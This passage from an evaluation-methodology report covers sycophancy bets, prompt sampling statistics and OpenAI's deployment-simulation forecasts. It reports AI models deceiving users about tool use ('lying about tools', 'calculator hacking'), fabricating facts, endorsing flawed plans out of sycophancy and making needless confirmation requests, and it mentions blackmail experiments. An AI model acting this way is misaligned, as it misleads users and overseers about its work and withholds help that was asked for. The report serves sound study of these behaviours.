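| Population and weights | 400 plans combined with 100 templates for the user's messages. Half of the plans concern work, a quarter health and a quarter money. All combinations have equal weight. |
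| Exclusions | Conversations about plans whose error the model fails to identify when asked a neutral question about it. If fewer than 500 conversations remain, the prediction is void. Refusals stay in and count as not sycophantic. |
| System prompt and tools | No system prompt, tools or stored memories. |
| Language | English. |
| Sampling settings | The company's default settings, with one conversation for each combination drawn. |
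| Grader | The majority verdict of three people who know what the error is but not which model they are grading. A conversation counts if the model's last reply endorses the plan despite the error. |
| Summary | The share of the remaining conversations that count, out of 1,000 drawn at random. The prediction is right if the share is above 15% and wrong otherwise. |

The exclusion rule separates sycophancy from ignorance, because a model that didn't detect the error had no objection to suppress. But the rule also gives models with different knowledge slightly different sets of plans. That hardly matters for a prediction about one model but could distort a comparison between two.

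The user's second message needs as much care as the plans. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that sycophancy benchmarks each fix the number of turns, the wording of the challenge and whether the user names an alternative answer, without testing how much those choices matter. It cites an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that a model's sycophancy depends substantially on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion. The 100 templates should therefore include several kinds of challenge, and the opponents should report the rate for each kind as well as the overall rate.

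A model that disagreed with everyone would get a perfect score on this test. To catch that, the opponents could add some sound plans and agree on how often the model may wrongly reject them.

The sceptic might still object that the test isn't really about sycophancy, because it never checks whether the model praises bad poems. That objection is fair, since the different tests are only weakly related. The remedy is a separate prediction about poems, with its own threshold, because a combined score wouldn't show which behaviour had changed.

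### Who should draw the prompts?

Alan Chan made an early case for scoring predictions about models in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), written for the AI policy organisation GovAI. Chan imagines a regulator that must approve certain models before their release. The developer submits a model along with its own test results. The regulator then builds a more varied set of tests of the same kind and describes them to the developer, but doesn't let the developer run them. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. A developer that predicts badly would probably also be wrong about how the model will behave in real use, so the regulator might demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

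Chan uses accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions as an example of poor performance. That standard would be far too easy to beat when the behaviour is uncommon. If a model misbehaves in 3% of the tests, a developer who always predicts good behaviour will be right 97% of the time without understanding the model. Chan also suggests the better standard of comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers would help too.

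Chan also questions whether the predictions add anything, since the developer could run the wider tests instead. This objection is strong for a model that already exists, but much weaker for one that hasn't been built, because the developer can't test it yet.

Chan's procedure tests whether a developer can predict behaviour in new situations, but not whether the developer knows how common those situations are. A related proposal, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, suggests using new prompts for every attempt and giving more weight to more important prompts, though someone still has to choose the weights.

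In the sycophancy example, the opponents could publish the recipe, the weights and a few sample plans, and keep the rest of the 400 plans secret. If they published every plan and kept only the final draw secret, a developer could train on all 40,000 combinations of the 400 plans and 100 templates. To prove that nobody alters the plans later, the opponents could publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents. A public lottery held after the model's release could then pick the 1,000 combinations to use, so neither side could redraw until it liked the sample.

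A neutral party, rather than either opponent, should write and hold the secret plans. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that does a similar job for other kinds of AI. According to NIST's *AITE FAQ*, the programme keeps the test data hidden from developers, runs the models they submit, and publishes the scores. Its initial tasks involve quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, and NIST cautions that the results may not carry over to new data or tasks. NIST also tests only what owners submit, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to take part. If a prediction is about a publicly available model, the neutral party can test it without the developer submitting the model, because it can buy access like any other customer.

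Sometimes the opponents can't agree on a population at all. They can then each name one and forecast the rate on both. Suppose a pessimist chooses long conversations with distressed users, and an optimist chooses an ordinary mix of requests:

| | Distressed users | Ordinary mix |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's forecast | 40% | 12% |
| Optimist's forecast | 15% | 4% |
| Measured rate | 35% | 3% |

The pessimist was closer on distressed users and the optimist on the ordinary mix, so who wins overall depends on the scoring rule. If they add up the squared errors in percentage points, the pessimist wins with 5² + 9² = 106 against 20² + 1² = 401. If they compare ratios, the optimist wins, having been off by factors of 2.3 and 1.3 against the pessimist's 1.1 and 4. They therefore also need to agree on the scoring rule in advance.

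Forecasting both rates also shows what the two sides disagree about. If their forecasts are nearly the same, their real dispute is about how many users are in distress rather than how the model behaves, and testing the model can't settle that.

Plans sometimes have to change, for example because a company withdraws a model halfway through the test. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval* (2026), propose that testers submit their plan to a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately, before collecting data. Testers can still depart from the plan, but they explain every departure in a final report.

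Two opponents would need stricter rules, because even an explained change can favour one side. They could allow any amendment both accept until the draw. After that, they could allow only repairs to problems they had listed beforehand, and report the result with and without each repair. They should also try out the grading instructions and message templates on plans they won't use in the final test. The International Network calls failing to keep such material separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in testing what a model can do.

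### Leaked prompts and the cost of secrecy

Published prompts can end up in training data unintentionally, because developers collect text from across the web. The safety chapter of the EU's code for developers, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), mentions one precaution, the canary string. This is a distinctive piece of text that testers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. It works only if developers search for the string and anyone who copies the prompts includes it.

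Secret prompts can also leak, because a tester who sends them to a commercial service reveals them to the company that runs it. They may therefore be secret only until their first use on that company's models. NIST's arrangement avoids this by having developers hand over the model instead, but a company may be reluctant to hand over its most valuable product.

Training that lowers the score can be legitimate. If a developer reads the recipe and teaches its model to stand firm in all such conversations, the rate falls because the behaviour has changed, and the prediction ought to fail. The score becomes misleading when a model learns the right answers to the test prompts but behaves as before on the rest of the population. Testers can check for this by comparing the model's results on published prompts with its results on new ones from the same generator. They also need to test situations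 that the recipe can't produce, because the improvement may not extend beyond the recipe, as Anthropic's blackmail experiments showed.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a test is fair. Noël had to compare many descriptions of ordinary use to show that changing the description reversed a trend. A reader who sees only the score from one secret description can't tell whether another would have given the opposite result.

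McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest a compromise in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The developer leaves dangerous details out of its public report, shows them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Prompts about flawed business plans are harmless, so the opponents in the example could publish everything once they had scored the prediction. They would then need new plans for the next model, and a change in the rate could come from the plans instead of the model. Keeping some of the old plans unpublished for reuse would make the results for the two models easier to compare.

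### What current rules and standards require

The EU's code partly requires this kind of record. Signatories commit to keeping a detailed description of their safety tests for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and to giving it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also show that the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, for instance by documenting how the test conditions differ from real ones. But the code's documentation measure doesn't cover how likely each kind of input is, and the public may see only a summary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is optional, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

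*STREAM* asks for more specific information, including the number of test items, a sample item with a response, the exact model version and the grading method. It also asks what results would have contradicted the developer's conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. But the standard is voluntary and covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities rather than propensities.

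The International Network's guide recommends recording prompt templates, sampling settings, the provider, the scoring method and complete test logs. It explicitly excludes propensity evaluations. When NIST requested comments in early 2026 on its own draft guide to benchmark testing, it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests were "only beginning to emerge".

Published results usually omit at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models across many kinds of benchmark. At least one such detail was missing from the public record for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where developers and outside organisations had both reported the same result, the outside organisations had supplied 16.6%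 of these details and the developers none. When several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some developers may have kept fuller records privately, but readers can't use those to explain the differences.

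## How many prompts does a measured rate need?

Even when a prediction specifies its inputs completely, testers can run only a limited number of prompts and sample only so many answers to each. The number of prompts they need depends mainly on how much the behaviour varies between prompts. To measure a rate near 20% with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, they need at least 4 prompts if the behaviour varies little and at least 45 if it varies a lot. Sampling more answers per prompt can't make up for using too few prompts, because the extra answers give information only about the prompts already used.

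### New prompts and repeated answers

Suppose a tester draws P prompts at random from the input distribution D, samples R answers to each, and averages the results. The estimate can miss the true rate because the prompts happen to be unusually provocative or tame, or because the sampled answers happen to be unrepresentative. Its variance is the sum of the two effects:

Var = σ_b²/P + σ_w²/(P × R)

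The between-prompt variance σ_b² measures how much the elicitation probability p(x) differs across prompts. The within-prompt variance σ_w² is the average of p(x) × (1 − p(x)) and measures the randomness of single answers. The square root of the total is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term.

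Take the invented model from the example of picking three prompts out of thirty, with an average rate of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points between prompts. Then σ_b² is 0.01, and σ_w² is 0.20 − 0.20² − 0.01 = 0.15. A tester who can afford 1,000 answers could divide them in several ways:

| Prompts | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.4 points |
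| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |

In the single-prompt design, the answers also can't show how far the prompt's rate is from the rate over D. If the chosen prompt has an elicitation probability of 20%, the variation among its 1,000 answers gives a standard error of only 1.3 points. That figure is correct for the one prompt, but the rate over D could easily be 10 points away from that prompt's rate.

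If prompts cost nothing, the best design uses one answer per prompt. If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as c answers, the cheapest design uses about √(c × σ_w²/σ_b²) answers per prompt. In the example, with c = 20, that is about 17.

The formula also gives the minimum number of prompts. A margin of 3 points either side, at 95% confidence, requires a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even with unlimited answers to each prompt, the tester needs σ_b²/0.015² prompts, which is 45 when the standard deviation between prompts (σ_b) is 10 points and 4 when it is 3 points. Blumer and colleagues found standard deviations in roughly that range between paraphrases of one question. With only ten answers to each prompt, the tester needs about 112 prompts in the first case and 75 in the second.

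A tester who doesn't know σ_b can estimate it from a small pilot, but the measured rates will vary more than the true rates because each comes from a limited number of answers. With ten answers to each prompt, the measured rates in the example would have a standard deviation of about 16 points instead of 10. The tester has to subtract σ_w²/R from the variance of the measured rates to estimate σ_b².

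### A warning from psychology

Psychologists made the same mistake with words, which Herbert Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Schuurman (2011) explains Clark's argument that the words and sentences in an experiment are a sample of those the researcher could have used. If people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, testing more people gives more certainty about those 40 words, but the other nouns and verbs in the language might show no difference.

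The resulting errors can be large. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the effect under study did not exist. In extreme cases, common statistical tests found an effect at least ten times as often as they should have, so a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% would be wrong at least half the time.

Researchers continued to make the mistake for decades. According to *The generalizability crisis*, psychologists routinely allow for variation between people, but few allow for variation between the stimuli and tasks they also want to generalise over. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same point about brain imaging. Most researchers would doubt a comparison between two groups of five very different people, yet many accept equally small sets of stimuli.

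Schuurman also reports the objection that carefully matching the words in each condition removes much of the bias. A tester can do something similar by running the same prompts with and without a threat, so that differences between the prompts' baseline rates cancel out. But if the threat has a large effect under some prompts and none under others, estimating the average effect still takes many prompts.

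### Comparing models

In a 1972 book, Lee Cronbach and three colleagues developed *generalizability theory*, a general treatment of such problems. The theory counts each choice in a measurement, such as the exam question or the marker, as a possible source of error. Researchers run a study to estimate how much variance each source contributes, then use those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with more questions and fewer markers.

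For comparing models, the theory gives the reliability coefficient that Noël used. In a simple design where every model gets the same P prompts and gives R answers to each, it is

σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mp²/P + σ_e²/(P × R))

Here σ_m² is the variance between the models' true rates, σ_mp² is the prompt-by-model interaction, and σ_e² is the noise in single answers. A prompt that raises every model's rate equally doesn't affect the coefficient, though it still distorts an estimate of any one model's rate.

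Only new prompts can reduce the error caused by the interaction between model and prompt. Suppose model A deceives 10% of the time on one prompt and 30% on another, while model B deceives 20% and 15% of the time on the same two prompts. Repeating the first prompt makes it more certain that A deceives less than B on that prompt, but averaged over both prompts, A deceives more often than B (20% against 17.5%).

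Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points for the models' true rates and 6 points for the interaction, and σ_e² is 0.15 as before. One prompt with 1,000 answers per model gives a coefficient of 0.40, and unlimited answers would raise it only to 0.41. Spreading the 1,000 answers evenly over ten prompts gives 0.83, and spreading them over 100 prompts gives 0.93.

Noël calculated that, to reach a common target of 0.80, the probe experiment would need about nine framings if the four Qwen2.5 models differed as much as published scores imply, and ten for the OLMo-2 models. The differences Noël measured between the Qwen2.5 models were much smaller, and with those, extra framings alone would not be enough to reach the target.

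Combining parts of prompts can make a sample look larger than it is. Noël's 36 framing pairs combined only 12 framings, and treating them as 36 independent draws more than doubled the apparent reliability. The sycophancy bet in the previous section has 40,000 combinations but only 100 message templates. If the templates' average rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, an estimate for templates in general would have a standard error of at least 1 point, however many combinations the testers ran.

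### Finding the largest source of error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory to several kinds of language-model test. In one, AI judges scored comparisons that people had made on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. Messing calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge with one wording of its instructions, and checked whether they contained the average over three judges and five wordings. The intervals contained that average reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed them around the result for that one judge and wording.

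Wording was sometimes a minor source of error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, three models averaged between 83.9% and 85.3% under four wordings. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, and all the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7%. Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which didn't ask for a letter, because many of its answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%, so one faulty template can make models look extremely sensitive to wording.

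In a safety test, the choice of AI judge was the largest source of variance. Differences between judges contributed 43.8%, and their disagreements about particular answers another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5%. Messing kept the tested models' answers fixed, so these figures don't measure how those models respond to rewording.

These results suggest adding different requests first and more wordings later. On MMLU, Messing compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls across a pool of 200 questions. A plan guided by the variance estimates added questions until they ran out and then added wordings. Asking each question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of this plan. With more calls, the plan had about half the error of using every question in only one wording.

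Published error margins often omit these sources of variation. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests programming agents on 89 tasks, and its leaderboard's margins count only the variation between repeated runs of those tasks. Messing examined 16 pairs of neighbouring models, and these margins separated the models in four pairs. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

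### Estimating the spread across 100 templates

An average can hide prompts on which a model does very badly. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate the whole distribution of scores across templates. They suggest the 5% quantile, the score that only the worst 5% of templates fall below, as a guide to what users with no skill at prompting might get.

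The direct method is to run every question with every template, which takes a lot of compute. Taking only a few answers per template takes much less, but makes each template's score inaccurate. With 200 answers divided evenly among 100 templates, each template has two, so its measured score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The average over all the templates may be fairly accurate, but the measured spread of scores between templates will be far too wide.

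Their method, PromptEval, borrows a formula that psychologists use to score exams. Each template i has a number θ_i for how much it helps the model, and each question j has a difficulty β_j. The chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

A template with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of a correct answer on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on a harder one with β = 2. PromptEval spreads the available calls so that every template and every question appears about equally often. It then fits the θ and β values to the collected answers, uses the formula to predict the rest, and combines real and predicted answers into a score for each template. Some versions also use features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that answers from one template also affect the scores of similar templates.

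Polo and colleagues checked PromptEval's estimates against complete results for 15 open models, 100 templates and all 57 subjects of MMLU. PromptEval estimated the quantiles accurately with about as many model calls as it takes to run two templates in full. Across the three benchmarks they tried, they report that it needed as many calls as two to four full templates. Median scores needed the fewest calls, and the extreme quantiles, which matter most for worst-case claims, needed more.

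The same method could estimate how sycophancy varies across templates, with "sycophantic" in place of "correct", but the experiments covered only accuracy and scores given by an AI judge. The formula also assumes that a template shifts the odds of a correct answer equally for every question, so it could not represent a template that made a model more sycophantic about health and less sycophantic about money.

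Later work also tries to learn more from few calls. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (November 2026) proposes beta mixtures, a flexible way to describe how probabilities are distributed between 0 and 1. Messing's approach helps a tester decide where to use the next thousand calls, whereas PromptEval estimates each template's score.

### Hierarchical models

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at the UK AI Security Institute for tests whose data come in layers, with repeated answers grouped by question, questions by topic, and topics by broader field. A hierarchical model estimates all the layers together and can include the wording of the prompt as another source of variation. The researchers designed it partly for expensive agent tests, which may provide fewer than 20 results each.

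The main technique is *partial pooling*, which moves each estimate towards the average of its group, and further when there is less data. Suppose the prompts' elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution with the average of 20% and standard deviation of 10 percentage points used earlier. If a model deceives in six of ten answers to one prompt, the pooled estimate for that prompt is 36%, not 60%. If it deceives in 60 of 100 answers, the estimate is about 55%. Pooling therefore also reduces the error from selecting a prompt whose measured rate was extreme partly by luck.

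The method is Bayesian, so it gives a probability for each possible value of the rate, which suits predictions with a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues point out that a score of 24.9% or 25.1% alone is a poor basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a 25% limit. If all rates seemed equally likely beforehand, a measured rate of 17% with a standard error of 1.6 points means that a prediction of "more than 15%" has about an 89% probability of being right. With the 10-point standard error of a single prompt, the probability is only about 58%.

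Partial pooling can mislead if the groups are wrong. If half the prompts contain a threat and half don't, moving all their estimated rates towards one average understates the effect of the threat. The tester has to give the two situations separate averages. The results can also depend on the tester's prior assumptions, particularly when there are few prompts.

The institute provides a software package, also called *HiBayES*, for analysing test logs this way. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used such models to check a rule for ending tests early. The paper compared full runs of 2,000 trials with the part of each run before the rule would have stopped it. Stopping early can avoid unnecessary calls, but a stable result on one set of prompts may still be wrong for others.

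### Official guidance in 2026

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that a single score can represent. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. A tester who runs every question in the fixed set has no between-prompt error when measuring benchmark accuracy, but still has it when estimating generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

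The guidance demonstrates a hierarchical model on results from 22 language models. Two sets of problems had the same average score, about 83%, but the scores varied in different ways. On questions about simple tables, models answered the same question fairly consistently, but scores differed more between questions. The pattern was reversed for questions about logical fallacies. According to the variance formula, extra questions would help more with the tables, and repeated answers would help more with the fallacies.

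The International Network's guide, published in July, recommends running each test item several times, calculating how many items the test needs, and stating a margin of error. It also advises using diverse items so that a shared quirk doesn't distort the result. Neither body sets a standard number of prompts, which is sensible because the right number depends on how much the prompts vary. The advice was written mainly for capability tests, so anyone measuring a propensity has to adapt it.

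### Who wrote the prompts?

All these methods generalise only to the population the prompts came from. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that contains no coded hate speech. Its estimates could be very precise, and no calculation from its results would reveal the omission.

In practice, the population is often whatever prompts another language model writes. Polo and colleagues had ChatGPT write 10,000 versions of the instructions for their AI judge, then removed near-duplicates until 100 remained. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, had GPT-4o-mini translate requests through two randomly chosen languages and back into English. Translation suits their aim, which was to separate the effects of wording and meaning by changing only the wording.

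Such paraphrases may be much more alike than real users' messages. Kunievsky and Evans note that people's style is often related to their mood and personality, and that models may have learned those associations. A frightened user may ramble, leave out important facts or plead for reassurance, which a paraphrase of a calm, complete request probably won't do.

Drawing prompts from a narrow population makes the measured rate look more certain than it is. Suppose 100 paraphrases, with ten answers to each, give a sycophancy rate of 20% and a standard error of 1.3 points. If users' own wordings produce a rate of 30%, the margin of error around 20% falls well short of that. Adding more paraphrases would only narrow the margin around 20%.

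Testers can check for this problem by using several writers and treating the writer as another source of variance. Suppose three language models and one group of people each write 25 prompts. If the rates differ greatly between the four sources but hardly at all within each one, the 100 prompts provide little more information about other writers than four prompts would, one from each source.

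## How well do forecasts over real user traffic work?

A developer with millions of users can take prompts from real conversations instead of inventing them. OpenAI has tried this with its GPT-5 series and published both the successes and the failures. Half of its forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the rate it later observed, and they usually got the direction of large changes right. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, and one was too low by a factor of 21.

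### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls the method *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which gives them a *prefix*, and discard the rest.
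2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and publish how far off the forecasts were.

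If x stands for a prefix, the forecast for a behaviour is

Σ D_old(x) · p_new(x)

and the rate after release is

Σ D_new(x) · p_new(x)

The forecast can fail in two ways. People may use the new model differently, so D_new differs from D_old. Or the model may behave differently in the simulation than in the product, so the researchers measure the wrong p_new.

The new model writes only one reply to each prefix, and the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If a new model tended to reinforce a user's delusions a little more with every reply, the simulation would miss most of the build-up. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

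### Which conversations the forecasts cover

The main forecasts cover ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information before the analysis. The data exclude Temporary Chats, conversations by OpenAI employees, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build products on the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also exclude conversations with file attachments, which the researchers' software couldn't handle.

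That left about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The sample of chats is large, but it excludes much of the work that companies and programmers give to models.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation, so the rates are cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers used the same graders before and after the release, so a grader that consistently missed half the cases would make both rates too low but would hardly affect the comparison between them.

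### Will a problem become more or less common?

For a release decision, the direction of a change can matter more than the exact rate. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes (GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4). In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

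Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model produced extremist content in that test, so it predicted no direction of change, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. That seems fair, because a test that every model passes can't predict a change, and the rate in real traffic rose almost 18-fold with GPT-5.1. But even then it was only 2 per 100,000 replies, so the simulation's correct predictions on extremism are based on very few cases. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times out of 10. That difference comes entirely from one category, help with violent wrongdoing, in two of the releases.

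In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. Developers don't know before a release which changes will be large, so it is more useful for them to know how often the simulation is right when it forecasts a large change. By the study's rounded figures, it forecast at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10. Both errors were for GPT-5.2, where the simulation forecast steep falls in graphic violence and in help with violent wrongdoing. Graphic violence actually stayed level, and help with violent wrongdoing rose.

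These are good results for a method that needs no specially written prompts. However, only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; the researchers made the others when they could already have known the outcomes.

### How close were the rates?

The table shows 8 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, chosen to include successes and failures. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
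|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where lying about tools became three times as common and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%. In the last four rows, the old model's rate would have been a better forecast than the simulated rate.

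Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates was 0.91. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that reproduced this pattern would score well. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used unchanged as the forecast. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

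The researchers had registered a formal test of whether the simulation would beat these unchanged rates. It scored each forecast p against the observed share θ by

−[θ · ln p + (1 − θ) · ln(1 − p)]

A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is p = θ. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gave no evidence that the simulation was more accurate.

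Three categories largely determined that average. The score penalises misjudging a common behaviour much more than misjudging a rare one by the same factor. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and its gain on lying about tools offset only the loss on fabricated facts. A different scoring rule could have produced a different winner, so the researchers were right to fix the rule in advance.

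Williams and colleagues also note that the simulation was closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. Still, the forecasts are meant to detect changes, and copying the old rates would never detect one.

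The simulation did better against the challenging prompts, with the lower score in six of nine categories. To estimate a rate from those prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. With only three points per line, the estimates could be far off. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line implied 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation forecast 12.0.

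### Simulated environment or changed traffic?

The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. In this behaviour, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. After the release, the researchers could investigate such errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This gives a third rate, which separates the two sources of error:

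forecast / real rate = (forecast / replayed rate) × (replayed rate / real rate)

The first ratio compares the same model in the same simulated environment on old and new conversations, so it measures the error from the shift in traffic. The second compares simulation and reality for the same model and traffic, so it measures the error from the simulated environment. The two errors can cancel: if the shift in traffic doubled a forecast and a poor environment halved it, the forecast would look perfect.

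The environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The shift in traffic can therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. They suspect the main fault was using different software from the system that serves real users, which they have since corrected.

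That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can foresee what users will do. But the split comes from a single release, in which one chat model replaced another that people used in much the same way. If people used a new model very differently, the traffic error could be much larger.

Traffic also changes without a new model. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, so the choice of measurement weeks can affect a forecast's score as much as the choice of model. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt, which OpenAI updates during a deployment. The researchers drew their prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent weeks might have worked better.

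### What happened to the registered forecasts

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It also registered the categories, the scoring rule and the measurement period, which ran from 7 to 21 days after the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The measurement period was over by then, but the researchers say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

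The team found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. An error in the calculations had made the challenging-prompt estimates worse than they should have been. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was.

Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage:

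| Stage | Categories won against old rates | p-value | Categories won against challenging prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release | 11 of 20 | 0.642 | 7 of 9 | 0.135 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.199 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the errors | 11 of 20 | 0.657 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values in the last column vary so much partly because they are based on only nine categories. The test assumes that each of the nine differences in score between the two methods could equally well have favoured the other method. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the signs, and the p-value is the share that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real result. That share was 69 of the 512 for the March forecasts, 3 for the revised ones and 24 after the corrections. The test also treats the categories as independent, although a single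 fault in the simulator could affect several of them.

The three rows measure different things, so the case against the challenging prompts looks strong in the middle row alone and inconclusive in the first row alone. The March forecasts show what OpenAI could have predicted before the release, and at that point the advantage was within the range of chance. The corrected figures give the best estimate of how well the improved method works on this one model. The final result is below 0.05, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmatory.

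Revising a forecast after a release weakens it even if nobody opens the data. By 20 April the public had been using GPT-5.4 for about six weeks, so anyone at OpenAI could have formed an impression of how it behaved. Outsiders also have to take the team's word that nobody looked at the data, because the conversations are private. The registration did make every change visible. Without it, OpenAI could have published the 0.006, or corrected only the errors that hurt its own method, and no reader would have known.

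### Looking for problems that nobody has named

The method includes an audit to find new kinds of failure, which counting known behaviours can't detect. The researchers know of only one significant new kind in ChatGPT during the study period, the calculator hacking that began with GPT-5.1. The audit found this behaviour in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so it would have given a warning before the release. But this was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers call it limited evidence.

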